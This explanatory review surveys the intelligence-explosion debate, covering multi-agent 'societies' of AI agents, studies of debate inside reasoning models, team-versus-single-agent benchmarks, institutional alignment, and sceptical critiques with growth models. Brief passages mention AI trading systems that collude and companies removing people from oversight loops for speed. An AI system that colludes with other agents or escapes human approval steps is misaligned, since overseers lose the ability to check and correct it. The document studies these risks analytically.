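Chan and colleagues' loop runs on millions of agents, which they treat mainly as extra labour. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), three members of a Google research team, think that how agents and people interact matters more than how many agents there are. In their Science essay, *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, they expect intelligence to grow "like a city", as eight billion people interact with hundreds of billions and eventually trillions of AI agents. They reject the idea that the singularity will be one huge mind that improves itself until it is godlike.

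### Larger units of thought

Evans and colleagues start from the claim that intelligence comes from the interaction of different points of view and has too many dimensions to rank on a single scale. On this view, there is no clear "human level" for a machine to pass, partly because human intelligence is already collective. For example, nobody could design and manufacture a computer chip alone.

In their account, each earlier leap in intelligence created a new social unit of thought rather than a better brain. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew. Language let people build on what earlier generations knew. Writing, law and bureaucracy then coordinated people over periods longer than a lifetime. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their effect on the whole economy, so the accounting system was, in a practical sense, more intelligent than he was. Language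 models continue the series because they learn from the written record of this social life.

The recent part of this history supports the argument best. Writing and bureaucracy spread within a few thousand years, too fast for changes in the brain to explain them. But the human brain had roughly tripled in size over the previous three million years, and some comparisons of primates find that diet predicts brain size better than group size does. Chimpanzees also live in groups, yet no way of organising them gives them language. The social leaps probably required better individual minds first, and the next one may require better individual models too.

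AI agents can copy themselves, which no earlier member of a society could do. Evans and colleagues imagine an agent that meets a hard problem, makes copies of itself, gives each copy part of the work and combines the results. A copy that gets stuck can start its own group, which dissolves after solving that part. People join in as "centaurs", the chess term for a human and a computer playing as one side. One person may direct many agents, one AI system may serve many people, or a mixed group may keep changing its members. The essay's early examples are Moltbook and OpenClaw, an open-source platform for agents that run continuously on a user's computer.

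### Debate inside a single model

The essay's main experimental evidence comes from *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which Evans and Agüera y Arcas co-wrote. The study analysed the text that reasoning models write before they answer. This text often reads like a conversation, with questions, objections and changes of mind, and the researchers call this a "society of thought".

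The researchers gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and following instructions to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four ordinary models. Another language model then read the solutions and counted four conversational behaviours: asking and answering a question, shifting to another point of view, setting two views against each other, and reconciling them. Its counts agreed fairly well with a human rater's. On the same problems, after adjustment for solution length, DeepSeek-R1 was 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart to ask and answer a question, and 21 points more likely to shift perspective. For QwQ-32B, the differences were 46 and 38 points.

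Reasoning models might produce more dialogue without benefiting from it, so Kim and colleagues also tested what happens when a model's internal activity is changed. They used a smaller relative of DeepSeek-R1 and the Countdown game, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Given 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, a player could answer (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. With a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates the activity inside a network into thousands of recognisable features, they found a feature that is active on expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!". Strengthening this feature raised accuracy on 1,024 puzzles from 27.1% to 54.8% and made all four conversational behaviours more common. Suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

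The effect is large, but conversation in general may not be the cause. Strengthening random conversational features helped only about 4 percentage points more than strengthening random features of other kinds. Most of the gain therefore comes from one feature, which the researchers chose for its link with surprise. Strengthening it also led to almost six extra checks per puzzle, and checking helps in Countdown. In the researchers' statistical model, checking and similar habits account for only about a fifth of the gain. But as *A closer look at the societies of thought paper* points out, some unknown internal process could be producing both the dialogue and the better reasoning.

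A training experiment gives stronger evidence. Kim and colleagues first trained small models on worked solutions to Countdown puzzles, written as either dialogues or monologues about the same problems, and then rewarded the models for correct answers. After 40 steps of the reward stage, a model trained on dialogues solved about 38% of puzzles and one trained on monologues solved 28%, although the two were almost equal by the end. With a second small model, the scores were 40% and 18% after 150 steps. Rewarding a model that had not seen the worked solutions made it produce more questions and more conflict between approaches, but hardly any more reconciliation.

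Evans and colleagues go further, writing that conversational structure "causally accounts for the models' accuracy advantage". According to *A closer look*, the study's own analysis attributes only about 20% of the reasoning models' advantage to social behaviours.

Later work also suggests that some parts of the apparent debate matter more than others. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) labelled 15,282 solutions from 15 small models. Reasoning models express doubt far more often than ordinary ones, yet solutions that expressed doubt were 14 to 16 percentage points less likely to be correct. Hard problems could cause both the doubt and the errors, so the researchers also compared repeated attempts at the same problem. In that comparison, doubt made no difference to a reasoning model's accuracy, but attempts in which it corrected itself were 27 points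 more accurate. This fits the idea that objections help only when the model acts on them.

There is also no good evidence that the voices in the text correspond to separate processes in the network. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) measured internal signals for eight roles, such as planner, explorer and verifier. The signals predicted correct answers about as well as random directions in the network's activity did, and they only weakly matched the roles visible in the text. However, the signals may be poor measures of the roles. Kim and colleagues do not claim that a model contains several minds.

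The experiments therefore support a claim about one model writing one text. Every "voice" comes from the same network and can draw on everything the others wrote, whereas separate agents may have different information, tools and goals. The result could count against using teams, because a model that can generate opposing arguments on its own has less need of other agents.

### Teams and single agents on the same budget

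Teams of agents often beat a single agent simply because they use more computing power. A fair test gives both sides the same budget. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, calculates how many separate answers from one agent cost as much as a debate:

k = K · T + (T − 1) · K · (K − 1) · r

K is the number of agents, T is the number of rounds, and r is the share of each call's text that the model writes rather than reads. The first term counts the agents' own calls, and the second accounts for reading one another's answers. If five agents debate for two rounds and r is one half, k is 20, so the fair comparison is with one agent that answers 20 times and takes the most common answer.

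Whether a team of agents does better than a single agent can depend on the baseline. In experiments by Choi and colleagues that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalyses, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time and a debate among five agents 71.5%. A vote over five separate attempts was right 74.7% of the time and used less computation than the debate. Across nine studies, teams scored on average 4.2 percentage points lower than baselines that either sampled several answers or had a similar computing budget. Teams did better on average in only one of the nine.

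Most of those comparisons use questions that an agent can answer by thinking. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested longer tasks that involve tools, using nine models and 260 combinations of model, task and team design. They gave teams and single agents the same total number of steps. The table shows the average success rate of single agents and of the best of four team designs.

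| Task | Single agent | Best team design | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 66.4% | +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | +2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39% |

The table favours teams because it shows only the best design for each task, chosen after the results were known. Across all designs, the average change was −0.3%. In financial analysis, one agent could study the news while others read company filings and examined the effect on operations. In Minecraft, a single agent could make an object in three steps: find the recipe, place the materials and craft. A team used separate agents to research the recipe, check the inventory and craft, and spent much of its budget on messages.

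*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gives a theoretical reason for such losses. A message that an agent writes about a document cannot contain more information about the answer than the document does. If one agent can read everything and use it perfectly, messages between agents can lose information but cannot add any. But real models overlook things in long texts, and Tran and Kiela expect teams to become competitive when a single agent uses its material badly.

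Some results do favour teams. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports that, with similar compute, debate beat repeated sampling by 1.3 percentage points, and a method that combines the answers of several models beat it by 2.7. *WybeCoder* (2026) studies programs that come with a proof of correctness. For a team that divided each proof into smaller goals, giving one team more model calls worked better than starting a second team, up to a budget of about 1,200 calls. For agents that worked step by step, starting again became the better choice after about 22 calls.

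Division of labour helps when the work can be split up, but discussion for its own sake usually doesn't. These results fall short of what the essay claims, though tests with a handful of agents are weak evidence about societies of billions. Comparisons at equal budgets also leave out the time that teams can save by working in parallel. A company racing its competitors might pay for some wasted computation to finish sooner.

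### Plurality and speed

Evans and colleagues cite Kurzweil's 2005 book for the godlike single mind and Vinge's 1993 paper for the singularity, but their criticism of the single-mind view fits neither man well. Kurzweil expected humans to merge with machines, and wrote in 2001 that ours "is already a human-machine civilization". One of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence was a computer network becoming superhumanly intelligent together with its users. The criticism fits Good's ultraintelligent machine or Yudkowsky's seed AI much better. It also partly fits Bostrom's "singleton", a single power that makes the most important decisions for the whole world, though he allows that it could be a world government with many people in it.

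Kurzweil's 2001 essay describes an explosion carried out by a group. He imagined a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent and a thousand times faster than scientists today, for whom a year would be like a millennium. They would use that time to improve their own minds. Once they were a million times faster, they would make a century of progress in an hour. The workforce that Chan and colleagues describe is also a group, and having many members does not prevent a group from improving itself quickly.

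Evans and colleagues do not discuss this case, but their essay suggests two answers. They would probably say that millions of copies working for one company are not a society in their sense, because a society needs different perspectives and real conflict. They also write that "humans remain in the loop", filling some of the roles in every institution. If people had to approve each important step, they would limit the speed of the whole process.

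The first answer would show that such a workforce is badly organised and might be less creative than its size suggests, but not that it must be slow. The second describes how the authors want institutions to work. A company would have a reason to remove people from the loop if doing so gave it an advantage, and the essay offers no mechanism that would stop it.

The two camps also use "intelligence explosion" differently. Chan and colleagues mean a sudden speed-up, while Evans and colleagues mean the emergence of a new social unit of thought, at whatever speed, so they can write that the explosion "is already here" without giving a growth rate. Jack Clark, one of Chan's co-authors, seems to accept parts of both views, since he reviewed the societies-of-thought study favourably in Import AI (2026).

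*From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), treats groups of agents and recursive self-improvement as separate paths from human-level AI to superintelligence that AI could follow at the same time. It also describes a "cooperative" form of self-improvement, in which specialisation saves resources and the group uses the savings to add members and narrow its specialisms, which saves more resources. Human societies grew partly in this way. Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food. Through such a loop, a society of agents would drive an intelligence explosion rather than be an alternative to one. But the paper notes that today's groups of agents gain mostly from working in parallel, because their specialists are often the same general-purpose model with different instructions.

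### Whether copies count as colleagues

If perspectives matter, a million copies of one model may be worth much less than a million people. A standard formula from statistics shows why. Suppose n agents each estimate something, such as the chance that an experiment will work, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Averaging their estimates is as good as averaging those of

n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

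independent agents. With a correlation of 0.1, 16 copies are worth about 6 independent agents, and 20 million copies are worth only 10. With a correlation of 0.5, no number of copies is worth more than 2.

Experiments show a similar pattern. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found that adding identical agents brought smaller and smaller gains. Two agents with different underlying models and personas did better than 16 identical ones, whether the agents voted or debated.

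But copies that do different work can learn different things. In *AgentFugue* (2026), up to eight copies of one model searched the web for answers to 100 questions and shared what they found. Individual copies did better as the team grew to about five. Beyond that, they stopped improving but still followed different paths, so adding copies continued to raise the team's chance of choosing a right answer. Larger teams also used more computing power, so the result does not show that adding copies is an efficient way to use it.

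In AI research, the value of copies depends on the job. A company that wants to run thousands of different experiments can give each copy its own, and shared habits of thought will do little harm. But if the company asks the copies which experiments are worth running, every copy may give the same answer, with the same mistake. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how far a group built from a single model can be more than the sum of its members.

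### Institutions for agents

Evans and colleagues also apply their view of intelligence to safety. Developers commonly shape a model's behaviour with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Evans and colleagues liken this to a parent correcting a child, and argue that it cannot scale to billions of agents. They propose "institutional alignment" instead, in which societies of agents would have roles and rules like those of a court, which works because judge, attorney and jury are well-defined roles, whoever fills them.

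They apply this first to government. A labour department's AI system could check a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination, and a court's could examine whether another branch's risk assessments meet constitutional standards. Without such systems, they write, financial regulators will be sending business graduates with spreadsheets to catch AI trading systems that collude. The principle, as in the US constitution's separation of powers, is that no concentration of intelligence should regulate itself. *A Society of Researchers* (2026) applies the idea to science, with institutions for populations of research agents.

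Having many agents is a weak objection to training with human feedback, because every copy of a model inherits the training. A better reason for institutions is that agents that behave well individually may still cause harm together, as traders can cause a crash that none of them intended. Experiments by Kim, Gu and colleagues provide some evidence that structure helps. Agents that worked without communicating multiplied the extra work caused by coordination failures about 17-fold, compared with about 4-fold when a coordinator checked their results. Structure had much less effect on final answers, where every team design made roughly 1.1 to 1.3 times as many errors as a single agent.

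Checks and balances also depend on independence, which copies may lack. Evans and colleagues write that an agent's identity matters less than its ability to perform its role. But if the company's hiring system and the government's auditor run on the same model, both may overlook the same kind of discrimination. Evans and colleagues want public systems to have distinct values, such as equity and due process. Different instructions may not be enough to make the systems that distinct, and governments might have to require auditors built on different models by different developers.

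The essay warns that fear of a single supreme mind could lead governments to pass laws against a technology that may never exist. The measures Chan and colleagues propose do not depend on that fear. Requiring companies to report how much of their AI research they have automated would apply equally to one machine and to 20 million agents, and would give outsiders the kind of check on private power that the essay recommends.

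## The case against an intelligence explosion

Critics of the intelligence explosion make two claims. Some say that intelligence cannot explode, because any system that improves itself runs into obstacles and slows down. Others accept that AI may improve very fast, even with machines doing most of the research, but expect hospitals, factories and courts to change far more slowly. Either claim could be true without the other. If agents made AI research a hundred times faster next year, the first claim would be much harder to defend, but hospitals might still take decades to change.

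### Chollet on brains and their surroundings

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the widely used neural network library Keras, published *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* in 2017. Good had treated intelligence as something inside a machine that a cleverer designer could increase. Chollet objects in AI Podcast's *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days* that this view relies on an unstated definition of intelligence. He sees the brain as one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes his summary that "our environment, not our brain, is acting as the bottleneck to our intelligence".

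If so, a better brain in the same surroundings would achieve little more. In his essay, Chollet points out that most people with exceptional IQ scores never make an exceptional discovery, and he doubts that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive for long. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky replied that human brains work well in many places evolution never prepared them for, including the Moon. That is a good answer to the octopus example, though the astronauts also needed rockets, spacesuits and the work of several hundred thousand people.

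Chollet also points out that no single human brain has ever designed an intelligence greater than its own. If this were possible, he writes, "over billions of trials, it would have already occurred" (quoted in Mind Matters, 2018). But hardly any of those billions of people tried, and nobody had a programmable computer before the 1940s. The argument also concerns one brain working alone, whereas an AI company combines thousands of people, many agents and the whole published literature. Chollet expected civilisation as a whole to build superhuman AI.

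Chollet makes his better argument in the AI Podcast episode *François Chollet*. He accepts that self-improvement is real but says it typically doesn't cause an explosion, because no system exists in isolation. When one part improves, another becomes the bottleneck. His main example is science. Better theories and instruments help scientists make further discoveries, and the number of scientists has grown exponentially, yet he thinks progress has been roughly linear. By his estimate, physics advanced no further between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950.

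Nobody has a unit for scientific progress, so this is hard to check. Even if Chollet is right about the past, though, the same pattern could allow very fast progress in future. A simple way to write it is

P = a · ln(E)

where P is accumulated progress, E is research effort and a is a constant. Progress is steady as long as effort grows by the same percentage every year, and faster growth in effort makes it faster. At the growth rates in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, 4% a year for human research effort and 25-fold for AI, progress would be 82 times as fast while AI supplied nearly all the effort, because ln(25) is about 82 times ln(1.04). Chollet could reply that laboratories and instruments cannot multiply 25-fold a year, so they would become the bottleneck. His case therefore depends on a shortage of something other than researchers, and the history of science alone does not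 show that AI research would face one.

AI progress has overtaken two of the essay's expectations. Chollet thought engineers could not raise intelligence very far by improving the "brain" alone, because intelligence was too closely tied to particular senses, upbringings and kinds of problem. Yet a single language model, with no body or childhood, can write software, discuss law and prove theorems. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic working with its model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, then perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Chollet also expected superhuman AI to take longer than people can easily imagine, but it took about nine years for some well-defined mathematical problems.

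Other parts of the essay have aged better. The models learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which fits Chollet's view that most human intelligence is stored in civilisation rather than in individual brains. His claim about bottlenecks is still unresolved, because some research, such as proving theorems in mathematics, doesn't need a laboratory.

### Thorstad on the burden of proof

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) makes a more systematic attack. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, is willing to assume that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes the claim that self-improving machines would then grow more intelligent at an accelerating rate until they exceed the average human by orders of magnitude.

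One of his two main targets is the argument that Chalmers gave in 2010. Leaving aside disasters and deliberate bans, it runs:

1. There will be machines as intelligent as humans.
2. If there are, there will be machines more intelligent than any human.
3. If there are, there will be machines as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.
4. So there will be machines that far beyond us.

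Step 3 depends on the proportionality thesis, the claim that design ability always rises in proportion to intelligence. As evidence, Chalmers compares Alan Turing with an average person. He writes that a relatively small difference in ability led to a large difference in what they designed, "a computer and nothing of importance".

Thorstad replies that one example cannot show that the thesis holds through a long series of generations, especially one from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. The example also depends on confusing intelligence with the ability to design things. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was, but much less able to design a computer. Turing's computers may not have had any design ability, so the example stops after one generation.

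His other main target is Bostrom, who suggested that an AI system could improve quickly by absorbing a huge collection of text such as the Library of Congress. Thorstad accepts that more data helps, but sees no reason to expect a gain large and lasting enough for an explosion. (A system can only read the library for the first time once.)

His own argument can be put like this:

1. Accelerating growth over many orders of magnitude is very unusual, so anyone who predicts it needs strong evidence.
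2. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.
3. A single part that cannot speed up limits the whole process.
4. Energy, money, materials and the laws of physics limit every technology.
5. Performance grows more slowly than the computing power behind it.
6. The leading arguments for an explosion do not show that AI would overcome these obstacles.
7. So an explosion is improbable.

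For step 1, Thorstad cites a famous 1960 model in which the world's population would become infinite by 2026 if its growth continued in the same way. Growth slowed instead. For step 2, he notes that a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Keeping up Moore's law took about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. He thinks artificial researchers would face the same problem, because it comes from the subject and not from the people who study it. This is a good reason to expect some drag on AI progress, but whether the drag would prevent an explosion depends on how strong it is.

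The bottleneck argument proves less than it seems to. Thorstad notes that making nine-tenths of a program's work instantaneous makes the whole program only ten times faster. But research that is ten times faster does a year's work in about five weeks. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as years of progress fitting into months, so this speedup would already qualify if it lasted.

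Step 5 has a problem with units. Across chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the search for oil, exponential growth in computing power brought at best linear gains in performance. In chess, however, performance means the Elo rating, which is a logarithmic scale. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, the odds in favour of the stronger player are

10^(D/400)

Every 400 Elo points multiply the odds by ten, so when a chess player's rating rises linearly, the odds against a fixed opponent rise exponentially. Thorstad can fairly reply that odds in chess don't measure intelligence either. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

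He challenged his opponents to name a measure of performance that does grow exponentially. One candidate now is the length of the software tasks that the best AI systems complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) reports that this length has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every three to four months since 2024. But companies also spent far more on computing power in those years, so the trend does not show what would happen if better AI were the only thing driving it.

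Thorstad shows that Chalmers and Bostrom did not adequately support their conclusion. But the claim that AI research will soon go several times faster for a few years is much weaker than the one he attacks, and its evidence comes from the records of AI companies rather than from Turing. Someone can therefore accept Thorstad's whole argument and still expect such a speedup.

### What is supposed to improve itself

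Another reason for doubt, which arises from Salvaggio's question about the "self" in recursive self-improvement, is that training on problems with checkable answers improves only the skills that somebody has found a way to score. Salvaggio accepts that this training has produced real gains in mathematics and programming. But an AI system that designed its own successor would also need to choose good questions and recognise a dead end, and agents failed at both in the experiment with unpublished papers that he describes.

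Each automatic score also replaces a human judgement, and the loop can be no better than those scores. Salvaggio compares a closed loop to a microphone next to its own speaker, where the sound feeds back until it becomes noise. Agents copied from one model share the same training and tend to converge on the same tasks. He thinks self-improvement needs more variety than they can provide alone, though he allows that developers may find ways to automate variety too.

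The microphone comparison fits copies that judge one another's ideas without testing them, but it fits experiments less well. When an agent changes a training method and runs it on real chips, the result may surprise every copy of the model and so bring new information into the loop. Salvaggio's point about missing scores is harder to answer, because a result can correct the agents only if they know what it means and are willing to start again. His argument is also more modest than Chollet's, since it concerns what evidence from checkable tasks can show, not a permanent limit.

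### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University make a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They predict that AI will transform the economy and society over decades. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can keep under control and that changes the world only as fast as people put it to use. They apply the term even to major technologies such as electricity and the internet.

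The essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes the invention of AI methods, the development of products, and their adoption. In a set of slides with the same title, Narayanan divides adoption in two and gives each stage its own speed limits.

| Stage | Example | Evidence of progress | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
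| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much users gain | A capable model may not be reliable |
| Early adoption | Individuals make simple apps | Surveys | People have to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

The usual example of adaptation is the electrification of factories. Owners who only replaced a steam engine with a large electric motor gained little. Most of the benefit came decades later, after owners had rebuilt their factories around small motors on individual machines and reorganised the work.

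Reliability explains much of the gap between a method and a useful product. Suppose an agent is 70% accurate. It may succeed on the same 70% of tasks every time, so that a company can safely give it those tasks. Or it may fail unpredictably on any task three times in ten. Narayanan (2026) said in a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, that most tests of agents do not distinguish between the two. His team measured accuracy and reliability in models that three leading companies released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

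Some failures appear only in real use. Systems that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, have often failed in hospitals, and self-driving cars took far longer than engineers expected because so many unusual situations arise on the road. The British magazine Prospect cites both as support for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra explains that this would slow development because companies have to wait for data from real use, and few people want to be exposed to a system's early mistakes.

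Programming is a useful test case because programmers adopted agents early. Narayanan estimates that writing and correcting code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest includes deciding what to build, and testing, maintaining and taking responsibility for the finished product. If agents did the coding instantly and nothing else changed, a project would be finished only 1.5 times as fast. He thinks the other two-thirds may even grow as coding gets easier.

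### What self-improvement would change

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write that their thesis would hold even if AI systems improved themselves, because many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems. For example, a model that redesigned itself would not remove the need for clinical trials. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that many readers find the thesis almost a tautology, and that the framework may need revision in a future too distant to predict.

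By July 2026, Narayanan thought a company might soon achieve recursive self-improvement of some kind, but he pointed out that the phrase covers very different things. At one extreme, a model suggests thousands of small changes to its own design and a program keeps the ones that work. He called this "glorified hyperparameter search", meaning an automatic search for better settings. At the other extreme, AI replaces the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people who contribute to AI research. He argued that none of self-improvement, humanlike AI, economic transformation and superintelligence implies any of the others.

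In that talk Ord also said that AI seemed nowhere close to making the great, surprising connections of human science. Within four months, AI had solved one Millennium Prize problem and helped a mathematician solve another. But both problems were already famous, so solving them doesn't resolve his doubt about whether AI can open up new fields.

In September, Narayanan responded to a chart from Anthropic showing how much of its work it had handed over to AI. He argued that a company can delegate tasks without automating them fully, automate tasks without automating the process that connects them, and automate the process without making faster progress. Once people understand a task well enough to specify it, they can give it to an agent, but they would still do the essential, hard-to-describe work between tasks. He wants to keep this human bottleneck because it also keeps people in control,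 and he suggests that governments regulate the fully closed loop.

If the bottleneck has to be defended by law, however, it may not last, since competition gives companies a reason to remove it. The comparison with electricity is also weakened by the fact that AI agents, unlike electric motors, can help the businesses that use them adapt, by rewriting software and helping to train staff. This might shorten adaptation considerably, though agents would still need permission from others to do work such as treating patients.

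### A century of technology in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast of a century of technological progress in a decade depends on AI continuing to improve for years. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they estimate that the computing power used to train the largest models could grow another 10,000-fold before it runs into limits such as electricity supply. If algorithms also become 1,000 times more efficient over the same decade, the combined gain is ten million-fold, or about fivefold a year. They estimate that this is roughly the gap between GPT-2, which produced grammatical but mostly meaningless text, and GPT-4, which could answer sophisticated questions about science and law.

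They expect fields with slow experiments to lag behind. Clinical trials, for example, often take 10 to 15 years, according to Narayanan, so even a drug that AI designed on the first day of a decade might not reach patients before its end. AI could design thousands of other drugs in the meantime, but those would have to go through trials too. A century of medical progress in a decade would therefore require shorter trials, or some way to predict their results, in addition to more researchers.

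Manufacturing has similar delays. Thorstad's example is computer hardware, which needs mines, plants, machines and power stations. He finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. But fitting a century of progress into a decade requires only a tenfold improvement over several years.

The two sides agree more than their conclusions suggest. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect laws, institutions and human decisions to lag behind the technology, and this lag is their main worry. They compare it to living through the last century's inventions while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If that century's events had happened ten times faster, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

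Narayanan and Kapoor think the gap between a capability and its effects gives people time and many opportunities to shape the result. But MacAskill and Moorhouse think it means people will face new weapons and concentrations of power before they have institutions to deal with them. Who is right may depend on the technology. Regulators can keep a new drug off the market until they have tested it, but they have far less control over an army or a criminal group that wants to use a new weapon at once.

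### Two views from November 2026

The economics writer Noah Smith suspects that the prospect of an intelligence explosion is the wrong frame for a debate about AI safety. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026), he writes that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether to slow down AI to prevent an explosion. His blog had already published the writer Ramez Naam's argument that diminishing returns make an explosion unlikely any time soon.

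AI could become dangerous without an intelligence explosion, through ordinary progress in which people do much of the research and companies buy more chips. A model that can find weaknesses in important software poses the same threat however its developers built it. But an explosion would give governments less time to respond. If new models arrive a year apart, a government can study one before the next appears, which it could not do if they arrived a few weeks apart.

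The philosopher Dan Williams is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics but thinks they concede more than they realise. He divides the view they oppose into three predictions: AI will soon automate most AI research and so greatly speed it up, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and those systems will transform the world shortly afterwards. Williams argues that the best objections concern only the speed and scale of these changes. In his view, progress may be slower, superintelligence more uneven and the transformation more gradual than believers expect, but AI is still moving in the direction they describe.

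He also thinks the believers have the better forecasting record on AI's abilities. In a 2022 tournament, a group of proven forecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI reached it in July 2025. This is a reason to distrust confident claims about what AI cannot do, but it is weaker evidence about the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor note that Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario was eerily accurate about the technology, but that he has conceded it did much worse on social effects.

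Williams's distinction between direction and speed also leaves out a disagreement about the outcome itself. Narayanan expects people with AI tools to remain more capable than AI systems acting alone, provided that society refuses to let AI run companies by itself. It is also fairly easy to be right about direction when the timing is left open, since almost everyone in the debate expects AI to become more capable. Williams is more convincing when he says that none of the sceptics' arguments is decisive, so governments should prepare for the possibility that the believers are right.

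### Evidence that would change minds

In his conversation with Cotra, Narayanan said there would be strong evidence against the speed limits he argues for if AI learned general skills from games and could use them in open-ended real work, or if simulations became truly convincing. Companies would then no longer need years of data from real use. For the other positions, the table gives observations that follow from their arguments.

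| Position | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Chollet and Thorstad: self-improvement slows down | Several generations of AI each speed up the next, with little growth in chips or human staff |
| Salvaggio: gains on checkable tasks do not carry over | Agents choose good research questions, abandon dead ends and do well at work that no program can score |
| Narayanan and Kapoor: transformation takes decades | Within a few years, hospitals, courts and factories reorganise around unsupervised agents and get better results |
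| Chan and colleagues: automated research could cause an explosion | Agents do nearly all AI research for a year or two, and AI improves no faster than before |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse: a century of technology in a decade | AI does far more research than people for several years, yet new drugs, materials and machines arrive at the old rate |

Some of these tests will be much easier to apply than others. Outsiders can see whether hospitals and factories have changed, and economic statistics will eventually show the effect. But only the AI companies know how much of their research is done by agents, how many chips the work uses and how fast their unreleased models improve. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether AI or a larger budget is making the models better.

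## Exponential growth, faster growth or a vertical asymptote

Even if the AI companies published those figures, and they showed each new system speeding up work on the next, progress could settle at a faster but steady pace, keep accelerating for years, or head for a vertical asymptote. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord works out what separates these cases and finds that an asymptote is harder to reach than most recent models imply.

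### What the exponent decides

Those models usually start from one equation. If A is some measure of an AI system's capability, the speed at which A rises depends on A itself:

dA/dt = k · A^p

The constant k scales the speed of growth, and the growth exponent p determines the shape of the curve. At p = 0, better systems are no better at research, so A rises in a straight line. At p = 1, doubling A doubles the speed of progress, so growth is exponential. At p = 2, doubling A makes progress four times as fast. Each doubling then takes half as long as the last, which produces a vertical asymptote.

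Any exponent above 1 has this effect, though the asymptote may be far away. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, solved the equation for an exponent of 1 + 1/n, with k and the starting value of A both equal to 1:

A = (n / (n − t))^n

This becomes infinite at t = n. If A starts out growing at a rate that would double it in a year, it reaches infinity in about 17 months with an exponent of 2 and in about 144 years with an exponent of 1.01. In the second case, the curve would be almost indistinguishable from an exponential for the first decade.

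Ord derives the exponent from a standard model of economic growth:

p = 1 + λ − β

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, so doubling A doubles the number of artificial researchers that a company's chips can run. λ measures how much the extra researchers add, and is at most 1 because they duplicate some of one another's work. β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. An asymptote requires λ to be larger than β, which means that each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles efficiency. Ord points out that this describes an explosion of labour rather than intelligence, because the researchers become more numerous but no cleverer.

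### Kurzweil, Vinge and Moravec

Moravec had started with a more explosive model. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers, so that speed V grows exponentially with knowledge W. If a fixed number of people do all the research, knowledge rises steadily and the result is an ordinary Moore's law. He thought it more realistic that people keep working at the same pace while computers contribute more and more:

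dW/dt = 1 + V

In suitable units, with the asymptote at t = 0 and earlier dates negative, the solution is

V = 1 / (exp(−t) − 1)

For a long time this curve looks almost exactly like Moore's law. If computer speed initially doubles every two years, the curve is still only 5% above the exponential less than nine years before the vertical asymptote.

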